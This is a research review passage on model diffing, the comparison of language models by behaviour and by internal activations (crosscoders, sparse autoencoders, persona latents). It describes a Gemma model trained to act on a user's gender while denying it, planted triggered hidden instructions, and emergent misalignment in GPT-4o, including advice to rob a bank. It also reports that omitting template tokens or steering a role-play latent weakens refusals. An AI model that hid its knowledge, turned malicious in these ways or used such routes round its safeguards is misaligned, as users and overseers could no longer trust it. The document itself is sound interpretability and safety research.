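Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues built the Gemma organism for *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025). They wanted models that act on a fact but deny knowing it. They fine-tuned Gemma 2 9B on 500 questions whose answers depend on the user's gender. When a user asks how much iron they need each day, for instance, the assistant gives the figure for most women aged 19 to 50. Another 150 examples taught the model to refuse when users ask it their gender, and 75 more kept it from confusing the user's gender with its own.

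The training worked. The fine-tuned model answered 400 two-choice questions, such as whether the user has two X chromosomes, about as well as the original model did when the prompt stated the user's gender.

Kempf and colleagues' two pipelines missed the assumption but showed that the trained version wrote shorter, less detailed answers, sometimes repeated itself, and made things up more often. The sparse-autoencoder pipeline also showed that the original gave more structured explanations with section headings (accuracy 97.9 per cent, frequency 86.8 per cent). These differences are real, but they are unintended side effects. A reader who didn't know the model's history might conclude that someone had trained it to be terse or careless.

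The training data may explain the brevity. Cywiński and colleagues print example answers that are each a single plain paragraph. They also mixed in ten times as many unrelated exchanges from Alpaca, a public set of instructions and answers, because a small, narrow dataset can leave conspicuous traces in a model's activations. Either source could have taught the model to write short answers. An earlier version of the organism had no Alpaca data, and the studies that diffed the organism do not specify which version they used.

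### An agent that writes its own prompts

A fixed set of prompts limits what a comparison can find. In an informal 2026 research update, Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team left the choice of prompts to a "diffing agent". This is a language model that questions two others and looks for differences between them. It starts from an everyday request, such as how to get red wine out of a white shirt, and has ten turns. In each turn it can ask for up to five answers from each model. The team instructed it to assume that the models are identical, test any pattern on new prompts, look for prompts that break the pattern, and report no difference if the pattern fails. A finding has to state what the difference is and when it occurs. The team ran the agent 50 times on each pair of models, with a different starting prompt each time.

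The team first gave the agent two copies of the same model to measure how often it reports differences that don't exist. If five of ten answers, five from each copy, show some feature, the chance that all five come from the same copy is only 1 in 126. But an agent that reads hundreds of answers can check many features, and a few of them will divide this way by chance. Because the models are identical, every reported difference is false, so counting the reports gives the false-positive rate. The team describes the rate as generally low and expects it to fall further if one agent proposes hypotheses and another checks them.

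This is a useful check on chance. But identical models have no real difference in length or layout that the agent could mistake for a difference in character, so an agent with a low rate in this test could still apply many wrong labels when it compares two different models.

The team then tested the agent on differences they had planted. They gave one copy of a model a hidden instruction with a trigger, such as replying in French when the prompt is under 30 words. A hidden instruction can change a model's answers even when its trigger is absent, so another language model checked each prompt, and the software added the instruction only if the trigger was present. The agent earned half a point for identifying the right behaviour and half a point for the right trigger. If its description of either was too narrow, it earned a quarter of a point for that part.

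It often did well. For the French instruction, it earned full marks for reporting that the model answered in French when English prompts were shorter than about 175 characters. But when the trigger was a spelling mistake, which none of the 50 starting prompts contained, one run missed the planted use of British spelling and instead reported a difference in how the models replied to "Are you Gemini?".

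Overall, the agent was better at identifying behaviours than triggers. The team warns that this may reflect their choice of examples, but the weakness matters for claims about character. In another test, they made a model reverse its usual indentation of Python code only when the prompt mentioned an animal. The agent reported that one model indented by four spaces and the other by two, without mentioning animals, thus presenting a habit with a narrow trigger as a general one. A model that is curt only when the prompt is curt could get a reputation for curtness in the same way.

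The indentation test was part of a comparison between the diffing agent and an agent that could question only one model. The team chose three changes that are hard to spot in isolation: reversed indentation, reversed use of LaTeX, and answers about 10 per cent longer than normal. The diffing agent almost always did better. It is hard to tell from a single answer that it is a tenth longer than usual, but a second model provides a baseline. All three changes affect length or formatting, so the result shows that the agent is sensitive to surface differences, but not how well it would detect a subtle change in candour or caution.

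### What the agents found in real Gemini models

Google DeepMind applied the agent to three pairs of Gemini models. Almost all of the 50 runs on each pair produced a finding, and Gemini 3.1 Pro picked the three most interesting for each pair. Even after that selection, much of the list concerns form:

- When asked for an enthusiastic tone in a spoken script, a product review or a diary entry, Gemini 3 Pro often added emojis. Gemini 2.5 Pro used capital letters and exclamation marks.
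- Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite ended every answer with an extra line break, even when told not to. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite did not.
- When refusing requests about severe violence or making weapons, Gemini 2.5 Pro often added the number of a suicide or crisis helpline. Gemini 3 Pro gave a short standard refusal and offered such help only if the prompt mentioned self-harm.
- Gemini 3 Flash wrote texts of an exact length, such as 37 words, every time. Gemini 2.5 Flash often missed the target and fell into clipped fragments when it tried.

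Both models were asked for enthusiasm and both expressed it, in different typography. Nobody would infer a difference in character from the line break, but a reader could easily take the model that uses emojis for the warmer one. The finding doesn't show whether one of them is warmer when nobody asks for warmth.

The helpline numbers are harder to interpret. Someone who compared only the refusals might call Gemini 2.5 Pro more caring. The agent labelled the finding "Crisis Helpline Over-triggering", treating the numbers as a reflex set off by the wrong prompts. The agent's reading seems better, because a request for bomb-making instructions with no sign of self-harm gives little reason to mention suicide, but the answers fit both readings. Prompts in which a user is in distress but never mentions self-harm could help test which is right. A caring model should respond to the distress, whereas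 a reflex tied to dangerous subjects would not be triggered.

### When a true difference gets the wrong label

Pope and colleagues provide the best evidence on how often a hypothesis can pass a careful test and still miss the real difference. For each of 36 descriptions of a person, such as a Hindu, a narcissist or someone interested in acquiring power, they gave one copy of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite a hidden instruction to answer like that person and left another copy unchanged. They asked both copies in each pair about statements on 35 other themes. A language model read sample answers on one theme and proposed a hypothesis. A second language model then used the hypothesis to judge which copy had written each of 80 new answers, without being told.

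On average, 34.6 of the 35 hypotheses passed the statistical test, but only about 65 per cent of the themes produced a hypothesis that matched the planted description. Another language model decided which hypotheses matched, and it agreed with two human raters about as often as they agreed with each other. The hypotheses that didn't match still separated the two copies well. Their average AUC, the probability that the judge correctly orders a random pair of answers, one from each copy, was 0.90, against 0.96 for those that matched and 0.5 for guessing. According to Pope and colleagues, the misses typically described a related but vaguer trait. So even with matched prompts, unseen answers and a correction for the number of tests, about a third of the themes yielded a description that was useful for telling the copies apart but wrong, or at least imprecise, about how they differed.

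A hypothesis can pass even if part of it is wrong, because the test scores how well a judge can use it to tell the models apart, and a list of several differences works better for that than a single one. Suppose a hypothesis states that one model is more arrogant, uses fewer headings and often brings up Albania. The judge can get nearly every answer right by looking for mentions of Albania, so the claim about arrogance passes whether or not it is true. Pope and colleagues warn that a validated hypothesis need not be accurate in every clause.

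One experiment changed ten facts in Llama 3 8B by writing new ones directly into the model's weights. One edit changed the city where a man lived when he died to Tirana, Albania. Afterwards the model often ignored the prompt and wrote about Albania, Belarus or the Soviet Union. It also tended to turn questions into assessment forms with rating scales. A third theme in the summary of differences was "ethical drift", meaning that the edited model more often endorsed dominance and more readily justified harm or deception.

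Pope and colleagues consider this drift a possible side effect on the model's values. The evidence for that is weaker than for the detour to Albania, which matches the edited facts. A language model wrote the summary from the validated hypotheses, and the themes it identified were not statistically tested themselves. On a yes-or-no version of similar questions, the edited model's answers hardly changed. Pope and colleagues take this to mean that one-word tests miss changes that appear in longer answers. They may be right, but a model that has strayed from the question can also write something that sounds ruthless without consistently leaning that way. One could test this by checking whether the drift remains when only answers that address the prompt are counted.

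The largest effect Pope and colleagues found raises a similar doubt. They compared Llama 3.1 8B with a version trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, and 108 of 135 hypotheses passed on statements about personality and values. The trained version's answers described it as an AI without goals or feelings and favoured human supervision, while the original's answers took on other personas and entertained secrecy and power. Pope and colleagues suggest that the effects of DeepSeek's training with human feedback carried over along with the reasoning. But if the original was the pre-trained Llama, as its name suggests, it had no settled role as an assistant. Its talk of power could then come from continuing the prompt in whichever voice seemed to fit, and the two models would differ in whether they have an assistant persona rather than in what that persona values.

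Pope and colleagues also cut answers off at 112 tokens, which limits how much two models' answers can differ in length. They told the model that proposed hypotheses to prefer differences in content over differences in style. This instruction changes which differences the hypotheses describe, but a judge that reads the full answers can still be influenced by their style. Adjusting statistically for style addresses that influence more directly.

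### Why both methods missed the gender assumption

Google DeepMind also ran its diffing agent on the Gemma organism. Like the two pipelines, the agent did not find the gender assumption. It reported that the original model wrote long answers with headings and bullet points, while the organism wrote single paragraphs with little formatting. It also found that the organism left code unformatted even when told to use Markdown, and answered logic puzzles without showing its working. When safety was at stake, the agent found, the original said that it was an AI and could not give medical advice, then offered help, while the organism offered help without the disclaimer.

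The last of these findings may follow from the others, since a model that writes one paragraph has less room for disclaimers. A reader who saw only that finding might well call the organism warmer or more human. A deliberate change in how the model presents itself is less likely, because the training examples about the assistant's own gender had it state that it was an AI.

The DeepMind team argues that the fault here lay with the model organism rather than the agent. They suspect that model organisms have other changes besides the intended one, some of them more noticeable. They describe many organisms as slightly "lobotomized" and add that ordinary capability tests might have revealed the damage.

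Kempf and colleagues think instead that their prompts gave the behaviour almost no opportunity to appear. They first confirmed that the organism did assume a female user on its makers' own prompts, such as a question about what to wear to a wedding. Then they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rate each of the 1,000 WildChat prompts for how likely it was to reveal such an assumption. Only 57 scored 4 or 5 out of 5. They sampled 200 answers to each of the 57 from both models. Two judges found that both models assumed a female user in less than 7 per cent of answers, with no significant difference between them. The result was the same for 513 top-rated prompts chosen from nearly 20,000.

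The judges were not very reliable. One of them read two answers about packing for Morocco, both with advice "especially for women", and counted one as assuming a female user and the other as neutral. Such errors could hide a small difference between the models but probably not a large one.

The two explanations can both be true, but for the pipelines the lack of suitable prompts is the better one. If more noticeable changes, such as shorter answers, had hidden the gender assumption in Gemma, they should also have hidden rare differences in Qwen, where the trained version's answers were also much shorter. Yet the first pipeline still detected Qwen's harmful advice, which applied to only 3.4 per cent of pairs. That pipeline collects many differences from each pair of answers, so a large difference need not hide a rare one.

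Cywiński and colleagues provide further evidence for this. They wrote everyday questions for which the user's gender rarely matters, such as what to eat before a run, and gave the organism's answers to a small language model acting as auditor. The auditor knew that the secret was the user's gender and only had to choose between male and female, so shorter answers were unlikely to have distracted it. It was right 51.8 per cent of the time, which is close to chance. When given descriptions of the latents active inside the organism, it was right 85.4 per cent of the time, so the information was present in the model but did not show in the answers.

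The diffing agent is different because it could have written a question about wedding clothes, and the DeepMind team's explanation is more convincing here. The agent's instructions are to end the investigation once it has validated one difference. With the Gemma organism, the first few answers already differ plainly in length and layout, so a run can finish before the agent has any reason to ask about clothes or health. There are also few prompts among the 50 starting ones where the user's gender could matter. The closest is probably a request to make fun of the user's outfit. Nobody has published the obvious test, which would be to tell the agent about the known side effects and have it look for other differences.

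The problem also arises outside model organisms. The newer Gemini Flash Lite uses more tables and equations than the older one, and any update to a commercial model may change its formatting along with its character. An agent that stops at the first clear difference will tend to report the change in formatting rather than the change in character.

### Traits that the prompts never bring out

Some traits also come to light more easily than others. In Pope and colleagues' experiment with planted descriptions, 88 per cent of themes revealed the description when it was a wish to influence the world, and 86 per cent did when it was Hinduism. The share was 38 per cent for opposition to immigration and 10 per cent for opposition to LGBTQ rights.

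Pope and colleagues found two reasons for the low figures. In some cases the model barely acted on the instruction, probably because its training discourages such views, and no choice of prompts would help much. In others, such as atheism or support for gun rights, the model acted on the instruction only when the subject came up. If a diff misses a trait of this second kind, prompts about that subject can reveal it. The results alone don't distinguish the two cases, since the diff shows little or nothing in either.

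The same team's test of unlearning shows why finding no side effects on one set of prompts is weak evidence that there are none. They compared Llama 2 7B with a version that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. On prompts about personality and values, none of 135 hypotheses passed. On prompts that asked the model to finish a sentence from Wikipedia, an average of 10 out of 50 passed, and those that passed described answers that were vaguer, less complete and more often wrong.

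The empty result also doesn't rule out a change in the model's values about as large as the effects found on the Wikipedia prompts. With 400 judgements for each hypothesis, an AUC had to reach roughly 0.6 to pass the strictest form of the test. The Wikipedia effects averaged 0.59, and some passed only because the correction for multiple tests becomes more lenient when several hypotheses succeed together.

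## Comparing internal activations: false differences, template tokens and refusal latents

Models' activations can differ in ways that never appear in their written answers, as with the Gemma organism's assumption about its user's gender. Researchers therefore compare activations too, but their tools also produce errors. One common tool marked thousands of concepts as new in a chat model when most of them were already in the base model.

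### How a latent gets called "chat-only"

At each layer and token, Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, computes an activation of 2,304 numbers. The individual numbers are hard to interpret, because a model packs more concepts into an activation than it has numbers to hold them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites the activation as a sum:

activation ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here b is a constant, each d is the direction of one latent (its decoder vector), and each f is how strongly that latent is active on the token. An f is never negative and is usually zero. To work out what a latent stands for, researchers read the passages where it is most active.

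Training an SAE minimises a loss that adds the error in the reconstructed activation to a penalty for using many latents. The classic L1 penalty is λ times the sum of f‖d‖ over all latents, where f is the latent's activation, ‖d‖ is the length of its decoder vector, and λ sets the penalty's weight.

A crosscoder is an SAE trained on two models at once. Both models read the same text, and each latent has a single strength f but two decoder vectors, one for each model:

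base activation ≈ b_base + f₁d₁_base + f₂d₂_base + …

chat activation ≈ b_chat + f₁d₁_chat + f₂d₂_chat + …

If a concept exists only in the chat model, its base vector does nothing to reduce the error, so training should shrink that vector to zero. Anthropic researchers, who introduced the crosscoder in 2024, therefore compared the lengths of the two vectors. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, put the comparison on a scale from 0 to 1:

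Δ = ½ × [(‖d_chat‖ − ‖d_base‖) / (the larger of the two) + 1]

They call a latent base-only if Δ is at most 0.1, shared if it lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and chat-only if it is at least 0.9. At 0.9, the base vector is a fifth as long as the chat vector.

Researchers trained a crosscoder with an L1 penalty on middle-layer activations from Gemma 2 2B and its instruct version, using web pages and chat transcripts. Of its 73,728 latents, 3,176 were classified as chat-only. Many of these were hard to interpret, which was one reason to doubt that they were specific to the chat model.

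### Two ways to produce a false difference

Minder and colleagues traced the problem to the penalty, and they call one of the errors complete shrinkage. Suppose a concept has strength 1 in the chat model's activations and 0.3 in the base model's. Set f to 1 and λ to 0.8, and let w be the length of a decoder vector. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, 2025) sets out the squared-error form of the loss, in which each model adds (strength − w)² + 0.8w. For the chat model, a length of 0.6 gives the lowest loss. For the base model, a length of 0.3 would reproduce the concept perfectly but add 0.24 in penalty, while a length of 0 adds only 0.09 in error. Training therefore sets the base vector to zero, Δ comes out as 1, and the latent looks chat-only even though the concept is present in the base model at 30 per cent of its strength in the chat model.

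The other error, latent decoupling, can occur even when the concept is equally strong in both models. Suppose both represent it by the same direction, always with strength 1. It is active in both models on 80 tokens, in the chat model alone on 10 and in the base model alone on another 10. An honest crosscoder would use a shared latent for the 80 tokens and two exclusive latents for the rest. But it could also drop the shared latent and let a chat-only latent and a base-only latent cover 90 tokens each. Both solutions reconstruct the activations perfectly, and the L1 penalty (leaving out λ) is the same:

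| Solution | L1 penalty | Times a latent is active |
|---|---|---|
| Shared, chat-only and base-only latents | 80 × 2 + 10 + 10 = 180 | 80 + 10 + 10 = 100 |
| Chat-only and base-only latents | 90 + 90 = 180 | 90 + 90 = 180 |

With the two-latent solution, someone reading the chat-only latent's 90 passages would take them all as evidence of something post-training added, even though the same concept is active in the base model on 80 of them.

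Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs in their crosscoder in which a chat-only and a base-only latent pointed in nearly the same direction. In 60 per cent of the pairs, the two latents were active mainly in different contexts. For those pairs, the models differ in when they use a concept, not in whether they have it.

### Latent scaling and the BatchTopK repair

To detect both errors, Minder and colleagues developed latent scaling. They take a supposedly chat-only latent and ask what multiple of it, β, best explains each model's data:

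β = the value that minimises the sum over tokens of ‖β f d_chat − y‖²

ν = β for the base model / β for the chat model

A ratio ν near 0 means that the latent is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means that both models share it. Minder and colleagues calculate it twice. To detect shrinkage, they set y to whatever the other latents fail to explain. In the example above, this gives a ratio of 0.3, the concept's true relative strength. To detect decoupling, they set y to the crosscoder's reconstruction of the activation, and the chat-only latent in the two-latent solution gets 80/90, or 0.89. They count a latent as truly chat-specific only if the shrinkage ratio is below 0.2 and the decoupling ratio is below 0.5, and most of the 3,176 latents failed this test.

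The fix was to replace the L1 penalty with a rule called BatchTopK. For each batch of tokens, the crosscoder keeps only the strongest activations, on average 100 per token, and sets the rest to zero. This rule doesn't penalize long decoder vectors, so it removes the pressure to shrink weak ones to zero. Limiting the number of active latents also favours the three-latent solution in the table, because that solution uses 100 activations instead of 180.

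The new crosscoder had 134 chat-only latents, most of which passed both tests. These 134 don't cover everything post-training added. Minder and colleagues compared the 3,176 latents with the highest Δ in the new crosscoder with the old crosscoder's 3,176, and more of the new ones were chat-specific, whatever cut-off they chose. They saw the same pattern in two Llama models.

BatchTopK has its own bias, towards shared latents. A latent that lowers the error by 0.6 in each model lowers the total error by 1.2, so it takes precedence over one that lowers it by 1.0 in the chat model alone. A rare trait found in only one model could therefore be displaced by a common concept found in both.

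### Latents on template tokens

Minder and colleagues report that 40 per cent of the 134 latents are active mainly on chat-template tokens, and that 67 per cent have at least a third of their activity there. Another group had earlier trained an L1 crosscoder on the same models and layer without using the template. Only 1.6 per cent of its latents were chat-only, compared with 4.3 per cent in Minder and colleagues' L1 crosscoder. Minder and colleagues suggest the missing template and the earlier crosscoder's smaller size as possible reasons for the difference.

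Part of this difference could be trivial. Unlike the chat model, the base model has presumably seen the template's markers rarely or never, so the two models would process them differently even if training had changed nothing else. In the Llama experiments, the embeddings of some markers (the vectors a model starts from when it reads a token) differed so much between the two models that Minder and colleagues replaced those markers with ordinary line breaks and hash signs.

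A latent that is active on a template token can still carry information about the conversation. Minder and colleagues ran the later layers of the chat model on the chat model's own activations at template tokens and the base model's activations everywhere else. The resulting predictions were at least as close to the chat model's as those they got by adding the most chat-specific half of the latents to the base model's activations. The later layers can attend to the template tokens while the model generates an answer, so information computed at those tokens can influence every word.

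A model's decision to refuse seems to form at the template tokens that normally follow the user's message. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) reports that every model tested refused fewer harmful requests when the prompt lacked these tokens. Its explanation is that models encode harmfulness at the end of the request and form the refusal at the template tokens. In *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), researchers inserted the marker that opens the assistant's turn into the middle of a harmful answer. Latents linked to refusal, almost inactive until then, became active on the marker, and the model switched to refusing.

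Keeping the template fixed and changing the message separates latents that respond to the format from latents that represent a decision. A latent that is equally active after "Hi" and after a request for a bomb recipe marks the start of a turn, while one that is active only after the bomb request is evidence of how the model treats that request.

### Refusals, false statements and personal questions

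Minder and colleagues tested their interpretations this way with short messages of their own. The table shows some of the chat-only latents they could interpret and how much of each latent's activity falls on template tokens.

| What the latent responds to | Share on template tokens |
|---|---|
| Requests for harmful instructions | 27% |
| Sensitive content in general | 48% |
| A refusal that the model has just given | 97% |
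| Questions about experiences, feelings and preferences | 28% |
| False statements by the user | 16% |
| False statements by the user (another latent) | 48% |
| Jokes | 68% |
| Requests for a summary | 50% |
| Requests for detailed information | 93% |

Different questions activate different refusal latents. "How to build a bomb?" strongly activates the latent for harmful instructions but not the one for stereotypes, while "Why are men so evil?" does the reverse. "Should sex hurt?" activates only the latent for sensitive content in general. To test whether these latents affect answers, Minder and colleagues steered the model with them, adding a latent's direction to its activations as it processed the prompt "How do I make cheese?". Steering with the harmful-instructions latent produced an answer with a statement that the model could not provide instructions and a mention of safety precautions.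 Steering with the stereotypes latent at five times its highest normal strength produced an answer with a warning against stereotypes. Both answers still went on to discuss making cheese.

These latents look more like rules about particular subjects than a general trait of caution. Two chat models might respond the same way to requests for bomb recipes, while only one objects when a user complains about the French. If the test prompts include many complaints about nationalities, that model will seem more cautious. A model with caution as a character trait should also be careful where no rule applies, for example by checking an ambiguous instruction before deleting files.

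The latents for false statements are more closely related to candour. One of them is highly active when a user says that the Eiffel Tower is in Texas and inactive when the user says it is in Paris. But detecting a falsehood depends on knowledge, and a model that detects one can still flatter the user by agreeing. To link the latent to candour, researchers would have to show that it leads the model to correct people, including those who insist.

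The personal-questions latent responds much more to "When were you scared?" than to "When are people scared?". It picks out a kind of question, and its activity alone doesn't show whether the model will claim or deny feelings. Latents for summaries, jokes and requested length have even less to do with character, since they help a model recognise what the user wants.

Character may also be hard to find among chat-only latents, because a base model already has to represent rudeness, warmth and evasiveness to continue a novel or a forum argument. Post-training may only change how often the model uses these concepts, and Minder and colleagues acknowledge that a crosscoder can't distinguish a newly learned concept from an old one with a new pattern of use. They also left the more than 60,000 shared latents largely unexplored.

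### Training on the difference itself

Dumas and colleagues tried a simpler approach that can detect such changes in use. They subtracted the base model's activation from the chat model's at each token and trained an SAE on the result. The subtraction removes whatever the two models share, so all of this difference SAE's latents can represent what changed.

To compare methods, they used the hybrid model again. They fed base activations into the later layers of the chat model and measured how far the resulting predictions were from those of the real chat model, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the distance between two probability distributions. Then they added what each tool had reconstructed of the difference between the models and checked how much of the gap disappeared:

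| Added to the base activations | Crosscoder | Difference SAE |
|---|---|---|
| The reconstructed difference | 60% | 88% |
| Only what the tool failed to reconstruct | 60% | 30% |

The percentages in a column don't add up to 100 because the effects of the two parts overlap. The crosscoder missed as much of what affects behaviour as it captured. A difference SAE with far fewer latents (2,304) still recovered 82 per cent, so the difference SAE's advantage does not come from having more latents.

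The 88 per cent refers to differences in next-token predictions, only some of which are differences in character. In Minder and colleagues' test, the gap between the models was more than three times as large near the start of an answer as over the whole answer. Models greet, apologise or refuse at the start, so a tool could score well by capturing stock phrases.

Aranguri, Drori and Nanda (2025), in *SAE on activation differences*, came across such a phrase when they trained a difference SAE on the same two Gemma models. One latent made the word "concerns" less likely, and they first guessed that it helped to make the model's language more positive. They then tested a hybrid model on a greeting that offered help with "any questions". The model continued with "or concerns" in 42 per cent of 1,000 attempts, but in only 2 per cent when the latent was added. The latent clearly affects what the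 model writes, but calling it optimism would mistake the wording of a customer-service greeting for a disposition.

Aranguri and colleagues also found a latent that made the model express uncertainty, even about questions with a definite answer, and another linked to role-play. Removing the role-play latent stopped the chat model from playing a character. Strengthening it led the model to accept a bizarre role-play request it would otherwise have refused. The same latent could therefore make a model seem more imaginative in one test and less cautious in another. They describe these findings as preliminary and suggest comparing more similar models, because a base model and a chat model differ in too many ways.

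### OpenAI's persona latents

OpenAI's best-known diff compared models that were more similar. Earlier research had found that fine-tuning GPT-4o to write insecure code also made it malicious in unrelated conversations, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues reproduced it in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) by training on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. For example, after training on bad car advice, GPT-4o gave suggestions such as robbing a bank when asked how to make money quickly.

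They trained an SAE on GPT-4o's activations for pre-training text, so that its latents would stand for concepts from that stage. They then searched for latents that the fine-tuning had made more active:

1. They ran GPT-4o and its fine-tuned versions on 44 prompts that can bring out misaligned answers, and measured each latent's average activity before and after fine-tuning.
2. Out of 2.1 million latents, they kept the 1,000 whose activity had risen most.
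3. They steered the original GPT-4o with each of these and kept the ten that caused the most misalignment without making the answers incoherent.
4. They subtracted the ten from the misaligned models, which reduced their misalignment.
5. They read the texts on which each latent was most active and gave it a name.

The most powerful of the ten latents, which Wang and colleagues call the toxic persona latent, is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Several others relate to sarcasm. The rise in the toxic persona latent's activation separated every misaligned model they examined from every aligned one. Its activation also rose when only 5 per cent of the training data was bad, while the misalignment score was still zero.

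The aligned models in that comparison included versions of GPT-4o trained on correct advice about the same subjects. The comparison of Qwen with its version trained on risky financial advice lacked this kind of control. Since correct advice did not produce misalignment, fine-tuning on medical or legal questions cannot explain the effect by itself.

This latent is the closest to a character trait of any in these studies. It controls behaviour on subjects far from the training data, steering with it can increase or reduce that behaviour, and its activation can rise before the behaviour appears. But steering with it made GPT-4o sound like a comically evil character, and it is also highly active on jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) that instruct a model to adopt a persona, so it may represent playing a villain more than lasting malice.

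A single label would also hide differences between the misaligned models. Those trained on obviously wrong advice gave more satirical or absurd answers, and a latent for sarcasm in fiction was more active in them. In models trained on subtly wrong advice, a latent for understatement was more active. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examined the latents whose activity fell most after training on bad advice. It found that latents associated with a helpful assistant suppress misalignment, which suggests that the training weakened the models' assistant traits as well as strengthening villainous ones.

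Wang and colleagues note that their conditions were favourable, because they knew which behaviour they were looking for, had prompts that brought it out, and compared models that differed by a brief fine-tuning on narrow data. When they ranked the latents using only the fine-tuning data, the toxic persona latent and three sarcasm latents were still in the top 100. But they don't know how the causal test would work if nobody knew which behaviour to test for.

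### Why the method failed on Gemma

Dumas and colleagues tried to reuse OpenAI's approach to compare Gemma 2 2B with its chat version. They looked for latents of a base-model SAE that were more active in the chat model, and what they found wasn't interpretable. They list five possible reasons:

- Template tokens may interfere with the pattern of activity.
- They had not filtered the latents by their effect on behaviour, as OpenAI did.
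- The base and chat models may be too different.
- Their SAE may have been too small or undertrained.
- They had trained it on a mixture of pre-training text and chats, whereas OpenAI used only pre-training text.

Nobody has tested these one at a time, but other studies offer some hints. *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models* reports a partial replication of OpenAI's result on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, with latents for villains and for gaslighting. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, also found a persona direction in Qwen 2.5 models. Removing it from a misaligned model cut the misalignment rate from 21 per cent to roughly half that. Moving it into a model that shared only pre-training with the first made 2.8 per cent of answers misaligned, against about 1.1 per cent for a random direction, so the transplant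 had a real but small effect.

Researchers can therefore find persona latents in some small open models. The replication on Llama and Qwen compared instruct models with fine-tuned versions of themselves, as OpenAI had done with GPT-4o. Both models in such a comparison have already been trained on the chat template, so its effect should largely cancel out. It doesn't cancel out when a base model is compared with a chat model, and because the template's markers appear in every prompt, latents that respond to them can rise to the top of a ranking by average activity. The template and the size of the difference between the base and chat models are thus the most plausible explanations for the failure on Gemma, although the smaller SAE could have contributed.

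Researchers can reduce the problem by choosing which tokens to count. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) excludes system prompt tokens because they are fixed instructions and not the model's behaviour. Its comparison also cancels out changes that come only from fine-tuning on a particular subject. Excluding all template tokens would be riskier because it could discard the refusals that form there.

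### Comparing models from different companies

OpenAI's method needs two versions of the same model, but a crosscoder can in principle compare any two models. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, were the first to try this on models with different designs. They first had to match up corresponding stretches of text, because the models split text into different tokens.

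Jiralerspong and Bricken also changed the crosscoder to counter its bias towards shared latents. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues had explained that a crosscoder learns a latent used by only one model only if that latent is active very often, so such latents tend to mix unrelated meanings. The dedicated feature crosscoder, Anthropic's “diff” tool, divides its latents into a group reserved for model A, a group reserved for model B and a shared group. It reconstructs each model's activations from that model's own group and the shared one. A latent reserved for A always has a decoder vector of zero for B.

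Because of this guarantee, the vector's length is no longer evidence. If a concept common to both models ends up in A's group, it will look exclusive to A. Jiralerspong and Bricken measured the risk with synthetic data containing 2,048 known concepts, 102 of which belonged to only one model. The new design found more of the exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder did, but usually also produced more false positives. They consider this a good trade for a safety audit, where missing a dangerous difference is worse than checking a harmless one. For a claim about character, a false positive is worse than a missed difference, because it becomes a false description of a model if nobody checks it.

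To check exclusivity in real models, they trained a separate linear map from one model's activations to the other's and used it to translate a latent's direction. They steered each model with its own version of the direction, and a language model rated how similar the effects were. Latents with the least similar effects got the top exclusivity score of 5. They call the score a proxy because a poor map can also make a translation fail.

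They compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, and GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, with a DeepSeek model built on Qwen3-8B. The latents below, unlike most in the reserved groups, corresponded to a meaningful difference in behaviour, and all of them scored 5:

| Latent | Model | When strengthened | When suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment with the Chinese Communist Party | Qwen, and a similar one in DeepSeek | Produces propaganda | Answers about Tiananmen Square more truthfully |
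| American exceptionalism | Llama | Asserts American superiority | No notable effect |
| Copyright refusal | GPT-OSS | Refuses a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich | Attempts song lyrics, mostly invented |

The researchers repeated the steering for the two political latents in the Llama and Qwen comparison on 30 prompts and had Claude Opus 4.1 rate the answers. Each latent had a strong effect in its own model and almost none in the other. When prompts were about other countries, the steered models still brought up China or the United States, so the latents don't represent propaganda or national pride in general. The party-alignment latent appeared in all five training runs and the American one in four of them.

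The sample is far from neutral, because Jiralerspong and Bricken first picked out latents whose automatic descriptions sounded concerning, and earlier research had led them to expect political ones. The copyright latent surprised them, so it is better evidence than the political latents that the method can find differences nobody was looking for.

### Character, policy or training data

The copyright latent is the easiest to classify. GPT-OSS refuses a kind of request that the DeepSeek model attempts, and a single direction controls the refusal. Strengthening that direction makes GPT-OSS refuse even a sandwich recipe on copyright grounds, which suggests a copyright policy rather than a more scrupulous character.

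The party-alignment latent also works like a policy and is narrower than a general trait. Qwen refuses a question about Tiananmen Square without steering, so the latent is relevant to what ordinary users see. But this evidence concerns only China, so it doesn't show that Qwen is generally less candid than Llama. Testing that would require comparing how the two models handle unwelcome facts on other subjects, such as flaws in a user's business plan.

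Llama can write boastfully about the United States when researchers steer it that way, but there is no evidence that it tends to do so otherwise. The absence of the American exceptionalism latent from Qwen also doesn't mean that Qwen lacks the concept. Jiralerspong and Bricken stress that "exclusive" describes how a model represents a concept, and that the other model may represent the same concept differently.

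Some latents mainly concern a model's identity. GPT-OSS has one that makes it say that it is ChatGPT, trained by OpenAI. OpenAI did develop GPT-OSS, but Dumas and colleagues got a similar claim from Gemma, a Google model. They replaced the base model's layers one after another with those of the chat model and asked each mixture who had trained it. The early mixtures named ChatGPT and OpenAI, and Gemma and Google appeared only after they had replaced layers 20 to 25. They attribute this to the chat layers supplying the idea of being a chatbot and the base layers filling in the most familiar name from the pre-training text.

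Researchers could find out where a latent came from by following it through the stages of training, as Nguyen did with the preference for harmless requests. A latent that is already active in the base model must come from pre-training text. If it becomes active only when the developers train on pairs of better and worse answers, those pairs are the likely source, though the developers may not have intended the effect. Researchers outside the companies can do this only for fully published models such as Olmo 3. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues raise the more basic question of whether exclusive latents reflect a difference in how two models process information or only in how they represent it.

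## Personality questionnaires and refusals: response habits and missing answers

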